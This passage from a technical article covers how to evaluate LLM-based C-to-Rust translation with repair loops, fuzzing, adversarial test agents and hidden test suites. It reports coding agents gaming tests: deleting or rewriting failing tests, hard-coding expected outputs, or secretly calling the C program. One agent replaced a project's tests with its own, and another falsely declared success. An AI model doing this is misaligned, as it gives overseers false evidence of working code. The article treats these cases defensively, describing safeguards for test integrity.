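Weiss and colleagues then tried 51 ways of rewriting the C code without changing what it does, such as renaming variables or replacing `for` loops with `while` loops. Most made little difference to the success rate. But one version of a file sometimes succeeded where another failed, and taking the best result for each file raised the five-run success rate by up to 9%. Those results were also selected with the fuzzer, so this gain needs a separate check just as the gain from feedback does.

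AdaTrans shows overfitting most clearly because it used different tests for repair and scoring. (One passage of the paper describes the repair loop as running the larger suite, but according to the results section the loop used two or three examples, and only that account fits the failures reported there.) In the run that Liu and colleagues analysed, 97 of the 104 translations passed their examples, but nine of those 97 failed the larger suite, so about one in eleven accepted translations was wrong. The larger suite can also miss faults. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, passing it doesn't guarantee that the two programs agree on untested inputs.

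SEDCoT's test suite was much harder to pass. With GPT-4o mini, 65 programs that had failed some of their generated tests passed all of them after repair, but no model produced a translation that matched the COBOL program on all 500 separate inputs. Those inputs include control characters and text where the program expects numbers, so some of the failures would matter little to ordinary users.

### Why passing the given tests becomes weak evidence

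The given tests are a fair check on the first translation, provided the model hasn't seen them. Passing 15 varied tests at the first attempt is real evidence that the translation works. Passing them after 20 rounds of repair is much weaker evidence, because the loop rejects any candidate that fails.

For a difficult program, each new candidate might have a 2% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong in a way that the given tests miss. A single candidate then has a 4% chance of passing. If the loop tries up to 20 candidates, the chance that one passes rises to 56%, and half of those accepted translations are wrong. The extra attempts therefore raise the risk of accepting a wrong translation from 2% to 28% with the same tests.

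In both cases, half of the translations that pass are wrong. Repetition matters because it turns many failures on difficult programs into passes, and a pass is least reliable on difficult programs. A project's overall pass rate therefore rises while the average accepted translation becomes less likely to be correct.

In real loops, unlike in this example, each revision builds on the last. Feedback makes a correct repair more likely, which is the reason to run the loop. But it also shows the model which inputs its next version must handle correctly, and that makes narrow repairs more likely. The balance between these effects varies by program, and only tests from outside the loop can measure it. Adding new tests between rounds makes the loop less likely to accept a wrong candidate, but once the loop has used those tests to choose a candidate, they too lose much of their value as evidence.

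### How the loop goes wrong

The most common problem is a patch that is too narrow, like the call to `trim()` that fixed " 12" but left "12abc" broken. In extreme cases, the patch checks for the exact test input and prints the expected output. One warning sign is a revision that contains strings or numbers copied from the tests. Another is a pass rate that rises on the given tests but not on hidden ones, although a team should compare the two only after the repair loop has finished.

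The model may also stop making progress, either by alternating between two versions that each break what the other fixed, or by making small edits that leave the same error in place. A log of the failing tests and error codes in each round makes this easy to spot. In AdaTrans, behavioural errors made up 42% of the unsolved cases in the first round of repair and 86% by the nineteenth, so late rounds mostly deal with wrong answers and crashes, which a compiler message can't explain.

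A coding agent that can edit files may weaken the tests while translating. In AdaTrans and SafeTrans, the model only returns code and a script runs the tests, so the model cannot change them. An agent with write access could delete a failing test, change its expected output, or widen a mask until it hides the difference. It might do so simply because it judged the test to be wrong. Reports should therefore give the number of tests run alongside the pass rate. If an agent removes five of 45 tests, passing all 40 that remain is a worse result than passing 43 of the original 45.

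The Rust program could pass unaltered tests without translating any of the C code. It could run the compiled C program and print its output, link to the original C code and call it, or read the expected outputs from the test directory. Signs of these shortcuts are a translation much shorter than its source, calls that launch other programs, C files in the Rust build, and tests that fail when the translation runs on a clean machine.

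### Protecting the tests from the translator

Telling the agent not to edit the tests helps, but nothing enforces the instruction, so the tests, the test script and the C source should be read-only to the agent. If a test appears wrong, the agent can report it in a separate file for a person to check against the source program.

After each round, the system should revert any change outside the directory that holds the translation. The simplest way is to copy that directory into a fresh checkout of the project and build it there with the original test script and build settings. Files inside the directory that affect the build, such as the list of Rust packages, need a separate check, because an agent can legitimately change them but could also use them to bring in the C code.

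The final test machine shouldn't contain the C program, so that a translation that secretly depends on it will fail the tests. The team can run the C program on the test inputs beforehand and store its outputs where the Rust program can't read them. During repair, the agent can try inputs on the C program through a separate service that returns only the output.

A separate validator should decide whether the translation passes. It can be a short script, as long as it runs outside the agent's control and uses the test results themselves, never the agent's summary of them. A second model can usefully compare the translation with the source to look for hard-coded answers and missing features, preferably without seeing the translator's explanation of its work. If the validator's findings go back to the translator for another round, any tests behind those findings become part of the given tests,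 so the final score needs other tests that the translator has never had to satisfy.

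## Generating further tests during translation

A repair loop can only fix the failures that its tests expose, so many systems generate more tests during translation. Some look for inputs that execute lines of the source program that no test has reached. Bosch's system used differential fuzzing. In some newer systems, an agent reads the source program and the current translation and looks for inputs on which the translation will fail.

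A function from a sound-card emulator shows how these methods differ. The C version packs four bytes into one 32-bit number by shifting the second byte 8 places to the left, the third 16 and the fourth 24. Hassnain found a Rust translation that shifts each value while it is still only 8 bits wide, so the shifts have no effect and the function adds the four bytes. Both versions return 24 for the bytes 24, 0, 0 and 0, but for 24, 211, 56 and 46 the C version returns 775,475,992 and the Rust version returns 337.

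The function has no branches, so a single call executes every line. If that call uses the harmless input, coverage is 100% and gives no reason to write another test. A fuzzer would catch the fault almost at once, because every input exposes it unless the last three bytes are all zero. An agent that reads the Rust could notice the 8-bit shift and choose an input that exposes the fault.

### Fuzzing both programs for differences

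*Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (Eniser, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLOURINE, a repair loop that gets all its tests from a fuzzer. The paper uses 408 code samples from seven open-source C and Go projects. Each sample consists of one function and everything it depends on, and the longest has about 600 lines.

FLOURINE's fuzzer generates inputs for the Rust function and converts them to JSON so that the source program can read them. It runs both functions, converts the source program's results back, and compares the return values and anything the functions may have changed, such as the contents of an array. If five minutes of fuzzing finds no difference, FLOURINE accepts the translation. Otherwise it prompts the model for another version, up to five attempts.

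Each failed attempt produces counterexamples, which are inputs on which the two functions disagreed. Eniser and colleagues tried four ways of continuing from there:

| Strategy | Faulty Rust code | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | discarded | not shown |
| Restart with hints | discarded | added to the original prompt, with examples that worked |
| Repair | shown to the model | shown to the model |
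| Repair as a conversation | shown, with up to three failed versions | shown to the model |

Both kinds of restart consistently beat both kinds of repair. The plain restart worked best, raising success rates by 7–21% relative to the first attempts. The counterexamples therefore helped to reject bad translations but did little to help the models write better ones. All five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, have long been superseded.

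Eniser and colleagues attribute this to the inputs. One of their functions, from a Go library for graph algorithms, takes a structure that contains several arrays and a matrix, so a counterexample is a long list of arbitrary numbers. They themselves found such inputs hard to interpret, and suggested selecting or shortening them. The COBOL experiments described earlier support that explanation, since every model tested did better with shortened inputs.

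Weiss and colleagues at Bosch got more from feedback in a similar loop, where the first round raised the success rate by up to 24%. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Bosch's feedback included compiler errors, which Eniser and colleagues repaired before they started measuring. The 24% therefore doesn't measure what the counterexamples contributed on their own.

Fuzzing also requires passing the same data to the original program and its translation. In 52.6% of FLOURINE's failures, the fuzzer couldn't convert the translation's data types, and some of those translations may have been correct. GPT-4o's overall success rate of 47.3% could therefore be too low. It could also be too high, because five minutes of fuzzing can miss a fault even though the fuzzer executed 97% of the lines on average.

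Random inputs work best on functions that accept almost any value. A program such as `csplit` expects a file name and a pattern in a particular syntax, so random text will mostly trigger the same few error messages. To test how the program handles valid patterns, someone has to write a generator for them.

Saving every counterexample as a permanent test is also worthwhile. FLOURINE's published procedure fuzzes each new candidate but doesn't keep the inputs that broke earlier ones. A later candidate could therefore bring back an old fault and pass if the fuzzer didn't find it again.

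### An agent that searches for failures

ACToR, an adversarial system by Li and colleagues, keeps all its tests and has an agent write the test generator. It uses two agents: a translator, which writes and repairs the Rust, and a discriminator, which looks for inputs on which the Rust and the C behave differently. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitations and another learns to distinguish them from real examples. In ACToR, the underlying models stay the same, and only the Rust code, the tests and the fuzzer change from round to round.

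With the default settings, the procedure is:

```
r = translator(c, T0)                 # repeat until r passes all 15 seeds
T = T0
repeat 10 times:
    repeat:
        B = discriminator(c, r)       # three new tests
    until B passes the checks, or the retries run out
    T = T + B
    while r fails any test in T and retries remain:
        r = translator(c, r, T)
return r, T
```

ACToR adds tests to the test set *T* but never removes any. When the translator can't pass every test within its retry limit, the loop continues with the latest version, and the failing tests stay in *T* for later rounds. A separate script confirms that the Rust compiles and contains no `unsafe` code.

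The discriminator's instructions are to look at the program's main functions before its edge cases, and to consult a record of the tests already added. Another script checks each batch of new tests:

- The batch must contain exactly three new tests in the required format.
- The C program must run successfully on all of them.
- Two builds of the C program, made with different compiler settings, must produce the same output on each test.
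- The C and Rust programs must disagree.

Under the prompt, all three tests should expose a disagreement, but the published algorithm requires only one to do so. When the retries run out, the algorithm adds the latest batch even if it has failed the checks. In a similar loop, it would be better to discard the invalid tests at that point, because the translator might otherwise use its attempts on a difference that no Rust program could reproduce.

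To find disagreements, the discriminator reads both programs, tries inputs by hand and maintains a differential fuzzer suited to the program. In ten translations that Li and colleagues examined, it made 127 changes to its fuzzers. Of these, 94 redirected the search to a different kind of input, usually because the existing fuzzer had stopped finding anything new. Another 22 followed up a confirmed disagreement by trying related inputs, and the remaining 11 were mostly maintenance. For `fold`, a utility that wraps long lines, neither the fuzzer left over from the previous round nor its first replacement found anything, but a further change exposed four separate faults.

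The fuzzer made little difference to the results. A version of ACToR without it passed 71% of the tests generated by the full version, while the full version passed 73% of the tests generated without the fuzzer. The fuzzer reduced the cost for six programs from $240 to $211.

In *BabelCoder* (2025), a test agent writes its inputs from the source program alone, so that a bug in the translation can't influence which inputs it chooses. But ACToR's discriminator reads the translation to look for such bugs. Both systems take the expected outputs from the source program. *MatchFixAgent* (2025) describes a tool for several language pairs that analyses a translation's meaning, generates targeted tests to find differences and then repairs them.

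### How much the search improved translations

Li and colleagues ran ACToR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the six Unix utilities described earlier. Translations made with the 15 seeds passed 89.2% of the hidden tests before the loop began and 98.2% after ten rounds. On a suite of 492 tests, that reduces failures from about 53 to nine.

Li and colleagues also asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to translate the same programs from the same seeds without the loop. It passed 94.7%. The weaker model with the loop did better by 3.5 points, or by 2.3 points using ACToR's average over three runs, 97.0%. Newer models have replaced both. They don't report a run of Opus 4.6 inside the loop, so the experiment doesn't show how much the loop would improve on that model's 94.7%.

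The loop helped with all seven combinations of model and agent software tested. With Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple open-source agent, it added between 4.7 and 8.8 points depending on the model. GLM-4.7, whose weights anyone can download, reached 95.3% even though it ran too slowly on one program to complete all ten rounds.

The six programs cost $201 to translate, or about $34 each, and each took around two and a half hours. Changing the number of tests or rounds had these effects:

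| Setting | Tests added per program | Hidden tests passed | Cost (default = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds, 1 test each | 10 | 94.7% | 0.86 |
| 10 rounds, 3 tests each (default) | 30 | 98.2% | 1 |
| 10 rounds, 5 tests each | 50 | 99.6% | 1.29 |
| 20 rounds, 3 tests each | 60 | 99.6% | 2.1 |

Increasing the number of tests per round from one to three gained 3.5 points for 16% more money. Returns diminish after that, and larger batches look like a much cheaper way to get the last 1.4 points than extra rounds. These differences are small, though. At 99.6%, a translation fails only about two of the 492 hidden tests, so the suite is hardly useful for comparing good translations. A harder suite might show that the extra ten rounds were worth the money.

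The larger experiment covered 57 BSD Unix utilities, such as `ls`, `cp` and `xargs`. They had no handwritten tests, so Li and colleagues ran each translation system's output on tests that another system had generated. (The section on scoring covers how to calculate and read such relative pass rates.) To compare ACToR with Opus 4.6, they used tests from a third system, which neither had seen. ACToR did better on 32 programs, Opus did better on three, and they tied on the other 22. Translating all 57 programs with ACToR cost $1,634.

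ACToR can also start from another system's translation. In *C2SAFERRUST*, Nitin, Krishna and colleagues (2025) first convert C to unsafe Rust with the rule-based tool c2rust, then have GPT-4o mini rewrite the result in pieces of up to 150 lines. Their system keeps a rewritten piece only if the whole program still compiles and passes its tests, and it restores the original piece after five failures. They report that the finished programs pass all their tests.

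On a separate hidden suite, however, the output of C2SaferRust for seven programs passed only 76.3%. After ACToR had worked on it, the figure was 92.9%. Hassnain's re-test gives an idea of the faults in such output. In the released version of `tail`, the option `-c 3`, which should print the last three bytes of a file, prints the last three lines. (His re-run of C2SaferRust's own tests caught this fault, so the claim that everything passed may not be quite right.)

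The 16.6-point gain comes partly from the search and partly from the change of model. ACToR used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much more capable than GPT-4o mini and might have fixed some of the faults just by rereading the C source. Li and colleagues don't report a run in which Sonnet 4.5 revised the same translations without new tests.

### Why higher coverage did not give better translations

The third system in the 57-program comparison was a variant of ACToR designed to increase line coverage. It used the same translator, the same seeds and the same number of new tests per round. But its test-writing agent read a coverage report on the C program and had to write three tests that increased coverage, without looking for differences between the C program and its Rust translation. Of the three versions that Li and colleagues compared on the six smaller programs, this variant's tests had the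 highest line coverage, but its translations were the least correct.

In the most quoted result, from the 57 utilities, ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the coverage variant's tests, while the coverage variant's translations passed 58.4% of ACToR's. This 36.7-point difference exaggerates ACToR's advantage because the two sets of tests differ in difficulty. ACToR's tests are harder because its discriminator searches for inputs that break a translation. The difference was 18.9 points in an earlier run with Claude Sonnet 4.

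The comparison is fairer for the six smaller programs, where both systems were tested on tests from the version of ACToR without a fuzzer. The full ACToR passed 73% of them and the coverage variant less than 40%. This may still favour ACToR somewhat, since the tests came from another version of the same system. But the gap is large, and it remained when Li and colleagues gave the coverage variant 25 rounds, at a cost of $220 against ACToR's $211. The variant still passed only 75 of ACToR's 177 tests.

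Coverage fails as a guide because executing a line once doesn't try the values on which two languages differ. Many of the differences between C and Rust lie in the way they treat unusual data, as with the 8-bit shift. Schesch and Ernst, in *Agentic C to Rust translation* (2026), list several more among the failures of their own translator, and Hassnain found others when he re-tested its output:

| Input | What the C program did | What the Rust translation did |
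|---|---|---|
| Text containing a zero byte | stopped reading there | processed the whole text |
| A very long line | split it or cut it short | read the whole line |
| A number followed by other text | accepted the number | reported an error |
| Text that isn't valid UTF-8 | processed it | crashed |

An ordinary line of text can execute the same reading code as any of these inputs, so once a test suite contains such a line, a coverage report does not show that the other inputs are missing.

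The coverage variant had a further disadvantage in the repair loop. Its new tests only had to reach new lines of C, which the current translation might already handle correctly, and a passing test gives the translator nothing to fix. ACToR's discriminator has to find a failure before it can submit a batch, so every round that meets this requirement produces at least one failure for the translator to repair.

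Coverage remains useful for finding features that no test exercises. ACToR's own tests covered fewer lines than the coverage variant's, and a discriminator that keeps finding faults in one part of a program may never test another. It is sensible to use coverage first, so that every option and error case has at least one test, and then to search for inputs on which the original and the translation behave differently. An ordinary fuzzer may be enough for that search if a function takes only a few numbers. An agent is more likely to be worth using on programs with structured input.

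ACToR handles only command-line programs that run in a single thread and give the same output every time. Libraries are harder because a test has to call functions in both languages and needs a rule for when two different data structures count as equal.

### An agent that tests its own translation

Schesch and Ernst's ACTOR, which is unrelated to ACToR, does translate libraries. An agent first translates the whole project and fixes any compilation errors. In a second step, called validation, an agent receives the C and Rust code and must test one against the other. For a library, it writes tests that load both versions, call the same functions with the same inputs and compare the results. It starts with the lowest-level functions and works up to their callers. The agent chooses the inputs and repairs any faults it finds.

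DARPA's TRACTOR benchmark has hidden tests, so Schesch and Ernst could measure what validation adds. They ran ACTOR with and without validation, using an agent program called Kiro. In the table, B01 contains small single-file programs and B02 contains larger programs.

| Part of the benchmark | Cases | Passed without validation | Passed with validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B01, synthetic | 85 | 83 | 85 |
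| B01, organic | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| B02, synthetic | 42 | 31 | 31 |
| B02, organic | 44 | 41 | 42 |
| Perlin (texture generator) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SPHINCS+ (digital signatures) | 128 | 36 | 128 |
| Total | 338 | 230 | 325 |

Validation raises the overall pass rate from 68% to 96%, but 92 of the 95 additional passes come from SPHINCS+, a single 6,611-line program. It compiles into 128 versions, depending on the hash function and security settings selected by the user. The benchmark counts each version as a separate case, so making or repairing one mistake in shared code can change the results of dozens of cases. If SPHINCS+ counted as one program, correct only when all its versions work, validation would raise the score from 194 to 198 out of 211.

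SPHINCS+ is also unusually easy to test. A digital signature has to match bit for bit, and almost any mistake in the calculation changes the result completely. As Schesch and Ernst point out, even simple tests will fail unless the Rust follows the same algorithm as the C. The program that reads a number with `atoi` is hard to test, because a wrong translation gives the right answer on most inputs people think to try.

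Validation accounted for about 58% of ACTOR's cost. With Kiro, the whole benchmark cost $93, so validation cost roughly $54 and yielded one corrected complicated program and three smaller gains. That would be worth the money for a team with a program like SPHINCS+. On the synthetic B02 programs, however, validation added about 4,000 lines of Rust, much of it unsafe, without adding any passes.

Both totals may somewhat overstate performance, because Schesch and Ernst tuned their prompts on the programs they used for evaluation. For example, they added instructions about multiple configurations after an early attempt to translate SPHINCS+ worked for only one hash function. Results also vary from run to run.

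Schesch and Ernst say that the agent's tests typically cover the parts of the code it already understands, so they may miss C's rules for converting between number types or its convention of ending text with a zero byte. On a second benchmark, CRUST-Bench, they found five projects with genuine translation faults that validation had missed. ACToR's checks are stricter than those of Schesch and Ernst's agent, which decides for itself when it has tested enough. ACToR's discriminator can't complete a batch with three tests that the translation already passes.

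### Generated tests and the final score

Once the loop has used a generated test to repair a translation, that test counts as a given test, just like a seed test. Li and colleagues note that a system usually passes almost all of its own tests, so they never use those tests to compare it with another system.

In an adversarial loop, the pass rate on new tests does not estimate how often the translation would be right on inputs that nobody selected. Before repair, the rate is close to zero because the discriminator looked for inputs that fail. After repair, it is close to 100% because the translator kept working until they passed. Mixed suites have the same problem. ACToR passed 95.9% of a set combining its own tests with the coverage variant's for the 57 utilities, but that set includes every test its translator had repaired against.

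The loop shows a team how much effort the discriminator needs to find a disagreement. If it finds three within minutes in round ten, the translation needs more rounds. If it uses up all its retries without finding one, the translation may be good, or the discriminator may have failed to generate the right tests. A log of the retries and time spent in each round is therefore a reasonable guide to when to stop, though it can't replace a score.

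Tests generated by another system can serve as hidden tests, and they may be much more demanding than handwritten ones. ACToR's translations of the six utilities passed 98.2% of the handwritten hidden tests but only 73% of those generated by the version of ACToR without a fuzzer. A translation can therefore pass nearly all of a varied handwritten suite and still have many faults that an agent can find. The 73% isn't an estimate of how often the translations would work for users, because those tests came from a search for failures.

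A team can also generate tests only for evaluation and keep them out of the repair loop. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) evaluates Reboot, a system that translates language interpreters, with a test suite that a coding agent expanded from about ten handwritten programs per interpreter. The suite was run only after the translation had finished. Tests for evaluation are written in much the same way as tests for repair, so a team has to decide before the loop starts which tests to hold back, and not use them until the loop ends.

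## Building a hidden final test suite

A hidden test can influence a translation even if the model never sees it. Someone tuning the prompts may know which hidden tests fail, and someone choosing which version to keep may have compared the versions' scores on the hidden tests. Keeping a suite hidden therefore depends on how people run the whole project as well as where they store the files.

### What hidden tests require

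The final suite must contain only inputs that the repair loop has not run, because repeating the tests it was given inflates the score just as counting the seed tests does. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing the text of the inputs. Near-copies inflate the score almost as much, since a program repaired to handle " 12" will also pass on " 13". A coding agent also tries its own inputs, so a team should compare the final suite with a log of everything the agent ran. Sometimes the agent and the test writer will have thought of the same input independently. Deleting those tests would leave only inputs the agent overlooked and make the score too low, so it is fairer to report the pass rate both with and without them.

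The agent must not be able to read the tests, their expected outputs or any notes about them. If it can, it may write special cases for the tests. Even an honest agent would treat the tests as part of the specification, and would get those inputs right without necessarily handling similar ones. Moving the files to another directory may not be enough. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* describes Reboot, a system whose agents could read the project's Git repository. Such agents could recover a test suite that someone had committed and later deleted. If the final suite is public, the team also has to block the agent's internet access.

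Someone other than the translator should write the tests. In *ORBIT*, Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to translate LTRE, a 1,212-line C program, in a single prompt. The Rust version compiled and passed all its tests, but seven functions were missing and six were empty stubs. The agent had replaced the C project's tests, about 450 of them, with 12 of its own, and several passed only because they ran unfinished code. Having a second model write the tests helps less if it shares the translator's blind spots. For example, if neither model knows that `atoi` ignores text after the digits, the test writer won't check for that behavior when the translator gets it wrong.

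Nobody should use the final tests to tune prompts, to decide when to stop or to choose between candidates. If a loop stops only when the hidden pass rate reaches 90%, every translation it finishes will score at least 90%. Tuning prompts on the final tests is harder to notice because the tests never enter the loop, but a single instruction can change the score a lot. When Schesch and Ernst removed the advice about multiple configurations that they had added to ACTOR for SPHINCS+, a version running on Claude Code passed 204 of the 338 TRACTOR cases, down from 319. The advice is sound and would probably help with similar projects. But because it was added for SPHINCS+, ACTOR's results on SPHINCS+ don't show how it would handle a kind of project that nobody had prepared it for.

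Finally, the expected outputs should come from running the source program. If a person or a model makes them up, a faithful translation can fail and a wrong one can pass, however well the team hides the tests. (The next section deals with finding such tests.)

### Reboot's given and hidden results

Reboot translates interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. They are hard to translate in pieces because a single feature, such as error handling, involves code in many places. So Reboot starts by removing features from the C program, one or a few at a time, until very little is left. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, the smallest version could only print fixed text. Reboot translates that version into safe Rust, then restores the features in reverse order, with a complete program and a matching set of tests at each step. One agent writes the Rust, others run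 the tests, look for cheating and review the code, and a manager agent decides what to do next.

The developers translated six interpreters this way with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost about $460 to $1,780. A researcher had to intervene 1 to 11 times per program, usually to clarify the task or insist that the agents finish it.

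| Interpreter | Lines of C | Given tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Line coverage, given tests | Line coverage, hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 8,325 | 851 of 851 | 134 of 146 (91.8%) | 88% | 82.7% |
| awk | 6,332 | 279 of 279 | 160 of 203 (78.8%) | 74% | 79.6% |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 134 of 134 | 99 of 126 (78.6%) | 85% | 80.3% |
| mujs | 17,090 | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 (74.8%) | 88% | 84.9% |
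| picoc | 8,486 | 154 of 154 | 139 of 200 (69.5%) | 81% | 82.2% |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 83 of 83 | 125 of 203 (61.6%) | 81% | 63.0% |

The generalization gap ranges from 8 percentage points for wren to 38 for pocketpy. The 100% pass rate on the given tests carries little information, because Reboot was not supposed to finish until it reached it. At one step of the awk translation, an agent declared success with 134 of 191 tests passing, and the researcher sent it back to fix the other 57.

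One of the researchers spent 10 to 20 hours on each hidden suite, studying the interpreter's features, writing about ten test programs by hand, expanding the set with a coding agent, and running all the tests on the C interpreter to confirm the expected outputs. The team made the suites before looking at any translation.

The hidden tests weren't written fully independently of the given ones. The same team had added given tests for projects whose own suites were thin, and shared habits would make the two sets similar. That would raise the hidden scores, so the true gaps may be wider. A researcher also supervised the translations and could have passed on hints about the hidden tests. This is unlikely, since nearly all the published messages repeat general demands, such as passing every test or removing all unsafe code.

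It is harder to tell how much the hidden tests differed in content from the given ones, because the paper reports line coverage for both suites but doesn't compare their inputs or count the features that only one of them tests. The paper is also inconsistent about the hidden suite's figures, which the text describes as coverage of the Rust and a table heading describes as coverage of the C. Coverage is similar for five of the six interpreters, but this doesn't show whether the hidden tests use different features or the same features with less familiar values. The translations passed every given test but failed 276 of the 1,096 hidden ones, so at least those 276 check behaviour that the given tests didn't check.

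Pocketpy's hidden suite missed more than a third of the code, so its 61.6% leaves a large part of the program unexamined. Pocketpy also had the fewest given tests for its size, under four per thousand lines of C, while wren had about 100 and the best hidden score. More given tests may well lead to better translations, but six programs are too few to establish that. The counts are also imprecise because they count test files, some of which contain several tests.

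### Two translations with the same given score

To find out what removing and restoring features contributed, the researchers also had the same agents translate each interpreter in one piece, using the same model and almost identical prompts. They did this for mujs and for a second version of mujs with 20 old security flaws put back in.

| Test suite | mujs, by features | mujs, in one piece | mujs with old flaws, by features | mujs with old flaws, in one piece |
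|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given tests (187) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Handmade hidden tests (218) | 74.8% | 65.6%* | 78.0% | 66.1% |
| Test262 (9,853) | 83.9% | 35.9%* | 76.7%* | 28.8% |

\* after fixes to the test harness

Test262 is the official public suite for checking whether an interpreter follows the JavaScript standard. It has about 11,725 tests for the version that mujs supports. The original C program passes 9,853 of them, and the researchers scored the translations on those alone. This is a good way to use a public suite, because a faithful translation should pass all 9,853 and should not be penalized where the C program itself departs from the standard.

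The mujs translation made by features passes 4,730 more Test262 tests than the other translation. The given tests could not reveal this difference, because both translations had to pass all 187 of them before their loops could finish. A team choosing between the two might well have picked the weaker one, since it ran the given tests faster.

The starred scores belong to translations that failed every test until the researchers made what they call minor fixes to the test harness. Failing every test suggests one shared cause, such as the way the harness starts the program or loads its helper code, so a score of zero would have hidden whatever else the translation could do. But if the harness works with the C program and not with the Rust, the two programs may differ in a way that matters to users. A team that makes such a fix should describe it and publish the scores from before and after it.

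The fixes don't explain the large gap on Test262. In the pair translated from mujs itself, the weaker translation needed the fix. In the pair translated from the version with the old flaws, the stronger translation needed it, and the gap was still 48 points. The researchers made each translation only once, so chance could have produced the gap, but the second pair makes that less likely.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the suite. The handmade tests put the two mujs translations 9 points apart, and Test262 puts them 48 points apart. The researchers suggest that their own tests, which took much less effort than a full conformance suite, were mostly easier, so both translations could pass many of them. Conformance suites also tend to contain many tests of the same feature. One missing feature can cause hundreds of failures, so the 35.9% pass rate doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of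 ordinary JavaScript programs would fail. The result still shows that the weaker translation was much further from the C program than either smaller suite suggested.

Test262 is public, so it may have been in Claude's training data. This could raise the scores of both translations, but it is unlikely to favour one over the other, because the same model produced both.

On the handmade suites for the other interpreters, translating by feature also raised the hidden score, by 6 to 20 points for awk, gnu-bc, picoc and wren. Translating pocketpy in one piece never produced a working version.

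### Other ways to keep tests apart

BabelCoder, which translates short programs between five languages, uses one set of tests for repair and another for scoring. In each repair cycle, a model generates ten new test inputs from the source program. BabelCoder randomly selects whether the prompt specifies complex inputs, difficult inputs or corner cases. It never uses the benchmarks' own tests during translation or repair, so they can serve as hidden tests.

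How much those hidden tests can reveal varies between the benchmarks that *BabelCoder* uses:

| Benchmark | Programs | Tests for the final score |
|---|---|---|
| AVATAR | 479 | about 20 per program |
| EvalPlus | 164 | about 16 per program |
| CodeNet | 1,000 | 1 per program |
| TransCoder | 464 | none supplied, so BabelCoder's test agent writes them |

A CodeNet translation can count as correct after handling one input, and CodeNet supplies 20 of the 29 language pairs in the main comparison. On TransCoder, the system that repairs the code also generates the tests used to evaluate it. BabelCoder's average accuracy of 94.18% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although its separation of the final tests is well designed. Anyone copying the design would also need to check where the prompt examples come from, because BabelCoder's prompt for generating inputs includes a sample test. If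 a program has only one final test, using it as the sample would reveal the entire final suite.

For the TRACTOR benchmark, Schesch and Ernst put the agent in an isolated directory that contained only the C source and its build files. The agent couldn't see the benchmark's tests or expected outputs and had to write its own. This kept it from fitting its translation to the benchmark's tests, but the researchers had tuned their prompts on the same programs. A separate trial partly makes up for that, because someone outside the project chose the program. DARPA's TRACTOR team picked the Git library libgit2 and ran six new translators on it. The team reported that only one, ACTOR, came close to a correct translation, though "close" is less precise than a pass rate.

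ORBIT needs seed tests for its repair loop, but the TRACTOR benchmark doesn't give its official tests to translation systems. Farrukh, Palit and colleagues wrote seed tests by hand, ran the translations, and then scored them on the official tests. They chose 13 of the 15 programs that other translators had failed on most often, leaving out two that ran for a long time and needed special configuration.

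Nine of the 13 translations passed every official test. Two passed 75% and 62.5%, and two passed none. One of the two that passed only some tests calculates the contrast between colours. The C program raises numbers to a power in 64-bit arithmetic, while the Rust translation uses 32-bit arithmetic and gives slightly different answers for some boundary values. The handwritten seed tests presumably didn't include such values, or the repair loop would have had a failure to fix.

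ORBIT's better-known result is on CRUST-Bench, a collection of C projects with Rust tests, where 22 of 24 translations passed their tests. That appears to be a score on tests the system was given, because an agent runs the project's suite at the end and repairs whatever fails. The difference between this result and the TRACTOR result is not a generalization gap, since the 13 TRACTOR programs are different and were chosen for their difficulty. Farrukh and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the available tests limits how much they can show about equivalence. They used Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5.2-Codex, which newer models have since replaced.

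Hidden tests can also target code that the given tests never ran. *Raw Pointer Rewriting with LLMs for Translating C to Safer Rust* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o mini, an older model, to replace raw pointers in the output of c2rust with safer Rust types. The system tests each change with the project's own suite and stops trying to replace a pointer after five failed repairs. Across 28 projects it removed 2,255 raw pointers. But the suites covered only 62.84% of the code on average, so the system could change some functions without any test running them.

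Gao and colleagues later had a model write tests for rewritten pointers in those uncovered functions. Of the 59 cases they checked, two were wrong. Ten volunteers who knew Rust had also reviewed 20 randomly chosen changes each, aided by explanations from GPT-4o mini, and had found nothing wrong. The two results are compatible, because at an error rate of two in 59, a sample of 20 changes would often contain no errors. The 97% success rate is not comparable with Reboot's hidden scores. Each change affects one pointer in a program that c2rust has already translated line by line, which leaves far less room for mistakes than a new translation of a whole interpreter. Any team with a coverage report could add tests for uncovered code in the same way.

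### How a hidden suite wears out

A hidden suite's scores become less reliable each time someone acts on them. Suppose a team has ten translations, each of which would pass 80% of inputs like those in the suite, and the suite contains 100 tests. Chance will typically move each score about four points up or down. If the results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average. A team that publishes this score will overstate the quality of its translation by about six points, even though no model has seen a test.

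Repeated use does more harm when each decision depends on earlier scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *The Reusable Holdout*. A holdout is data that analysts set aside to check their conclusions. Suppose a team uses a holdout of *n* randomly chosen tests to estimate the pass rates of *m* translations. Leaving out constants, the largest error among those estimates grows as follows:

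- √(ln *m* / *n*) if the team chose all the translations in advance
- up to √(*m* / *n*) if the team chose each translation after seeing the earlier scores

Scoring 100 translations as accurately as 10 takes about twice as many hidden tests if the team chose all the translations in advance. It can take ten times as many if the team used each score to choose the next translation. A developer does this by trying a new prompt, keeping it if the hidden score rises and then trying another.

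Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets analysts use a holdout many times. It stands between the analyst and the holdout and also has access to an ordinary working set, which in translation would be a set of development tests. For each question, it does the following:

```
d = score on the development tests
h = score on the holdout
if d and h differ by less than a noisy threshold:
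    return d
else:
    return h plus random noise
    reduce the remaining budget
```

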